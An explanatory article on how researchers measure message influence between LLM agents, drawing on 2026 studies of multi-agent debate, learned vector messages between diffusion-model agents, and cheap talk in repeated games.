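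### Who convinced whom in a debate

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studies debates between three copies of the same model. Each copy first answers alone, then reads the others' responses and answers again in every later round. In the control condition, called reflection, the agents go through the same rounds without seeing one another's responses. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of the messages from the effect of extra rounds of thinking. The benchmark has 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, and the researchers ran it on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters each.

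To see when agents changed their minds, the researchers made them answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. When the final answer changed, this early answer already matched it in 65% of cases for Qwen, compared with 22% during reflection. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. This suggests that agents often settle on a new answer as they read. However, the comparison includes only changed answers, and the changes in the two conditions may be of different kinds. Many changes during reflection could be random fluctuations that no early answer would predict.

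Editing the messages gives more direct evidence of influence. Batra and colleagues measured how much each version of a message raised the log odds of the peers' answer relative to the receiver's previous answer. On Qwen, the peers' final answers alone raised them by 0.59, their reasoning without the final answer by 1.31, and the complete responses by 1.95. The researchers attribute 69% of the influence to reasoning, but reasoning often makes the answer obvious, so deleting the final line may not remove that information. The split also does not generalize across models. The two separate effects nearly added up to the complete effect on Qwen, but their sum was 0.69 too low on Llama and 0.43 too high on Gemma.

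The stated author mattered as well. When the researchers swapped a peer's text with the text labelled as the receiver's own earlier opinion, the label "own" multiplied the odds in favour of a text by 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the labelled text elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference. A peer's described track record (strong or poor) also had more effect than its described status (professor or member of the public). An experimenter who replaces a message must therefore keep its label, or the comparison will mix the influence of the text with that of its supposed author.

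The tests of answers and reasoning edited the peers' responses together, so they don't show which peer convinced the receiver. Finding out would require replacing each response separately and then both together, since either one alone may be enough to convince the receiver.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

A diffusion language model starts with masked text and revises it over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to compress one model's internal state into four vectors and pass them to another. The same agent always received the vectors, and only its answer counted.

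Their first task splits a chain of facts between two agents. The researchers tested it on 1,000 counterfactual pairs. Within each pair, the receiver's context stays the same but the sender's fact changes, which changes the right answer. The changed fact can affect the receiver only through the message. In the second task, the receiver knows which of ten slots it needs a code for, and the other agent has the codes but doesn't know which slot to look up. The third task uses science questions from the QASC dataset and gives each agent one of the two facts needed to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

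| Task | No message | Original messages | Another case's messages | One late exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | not reported |
| Slots and codes | 9.8 | 100 | 0 | 10.8 |
| Science questions | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

When the researchers altered the sender's fact in the first task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. The second figure is better evidence of communication, because a garbled message could also change the answer but would rarely lead to the one that fitted the new fact. In the second task, a receiver without information would be right about one time in ten. The receiver scored 0 when given another case's messages, which means that it followed them to the wrong code.

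On the science questions, Gazzaev and colleagues report a content effect of 34 points, the difference between using the original messages and using messages from another question. They chose the other question to have a different answer and had trained the messages to preserve the answer's label, so a replacement could push the receiver towards a wrong option. Compared with silence, the original messages helped by 8.2 points and the replacements hurt by 25.8. The content effect therefore indicates how strongly the receiver follows its messages, and only 8.2 of the 34 points indicate how much it gains from them.

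Timing also mattered. On the science questions, a single exchange just before the decision worked better than four exchanges, but it failed on slots and codes because the other agent needs the request before it can find the code. The request affects the final answer only through the reply, so an experimenter who replaced the request but kept the recorded reply would find no effect on the answer, even though the request had made the reply possible.

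### One reply and the whole course of play

In repeated interaction, agents respond to earlier actions, so a message's effect on the whole course of play can differ from its effect on one reply. Suppose two agents each repeat the other's last action, and both have been playing A. A message makes the first agent play B once. In the next round the second agent plays B and the first returns to A, and from then on both switch between A and B every round. If an experimenter replaced the message but then continued with the recorded history, only the single action would change, and the later alternation would not appear.

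In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured effects of both kinds. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games with two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 games, the agents exchanged a short, non-binding message before each round. Without messages, agents switched from their previous action in 63.8% of rounds on average, and messages lowered this to 18.9%. This is a whole-course effect, because in both sets of games the agents chose every action and message in response to their own game's history.

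For the effect of one message, the researchers returned to recorded games with messages. They kept everything before the latest message fixed, deleted or replaced that message, and recalculated the probability pₜ of playing A in round t. Independent choices in two successive rounds then differ with probability

pₜ(1 − pₜ₊₁) + (1 − pₜ)pₜ₊₁.

The table gives the reduction in switching in percentage points.

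| Model | Messages throughout the game | Latest partner message, history fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.4 |

For Granite, messages greatly changed the game as a whole, but the latest message made almost no difference. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect builds up through earlier messages and the play that follows them. The second column can't be read as a share of the first, because the fixed histories already contain those earlier messages and the steadier play that came with them.

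The choice of replacement also mattered here. For Qwen, a few irrelevant sentences such as "Grass is green" reduced switching by 7.4 points compared with no message. The same sentences presented as the partner's message increased it by 8.2 points. The real message reduced switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and therefore by 21.1 points compared with irrelevant text in the same format.

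A message's effect also depended on the partner's last move. In a further test, researchers replaced a message about mutual benefit with one about maximising the sender's own score. For Gemma, this raised expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had last played A, but lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had last played B. Averaging the two effects gives a reduction of about 6 points, which is not accurate for either case.

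Lorè and colleagues regenerated whole games to follow a change through later rounds. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon that distinguishes the two kinds of message, then reran the ten rounds, removing the pattern each time an agent chose an action. Each altered game was paired with an unaltered one that had the same framing and random seed. Removing the pattern at one of Qwen's later layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. The intervention changes the model's internal activity rather than the messages, so it doesn't measure what a different message would have done. They also did not regenerate games with a random pattern removed, which would have shown whether any similar damage has the same result.

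The debate study also compares whole courses of interaction, because debate and reflection differ in every round. Batra and colleagues estimated the number of independent voters equivalent to three agents as 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. After twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the estimate was 1.02 to 1.07 for debate and 1.70 to 2.10 for reflection. Even after three rounds, debating agents were unanimously wrong more often than reflecting agents, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, while their majority answer was at most about 1 point more accurate than a vote before the debate. A test that edited one message and recorded one reply could not have detected this loss of independence.

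Neither study changed just one message and then regenerated the rest of the interaction. An experimenter could do this by continuing the same kind of replay past the next reply and having all the agents produce new messages and actions until the game ends. This would measure how far the effect of one message spreads. To measure what the channel contributes over the whole game, the experimenter would replace messages in every round.
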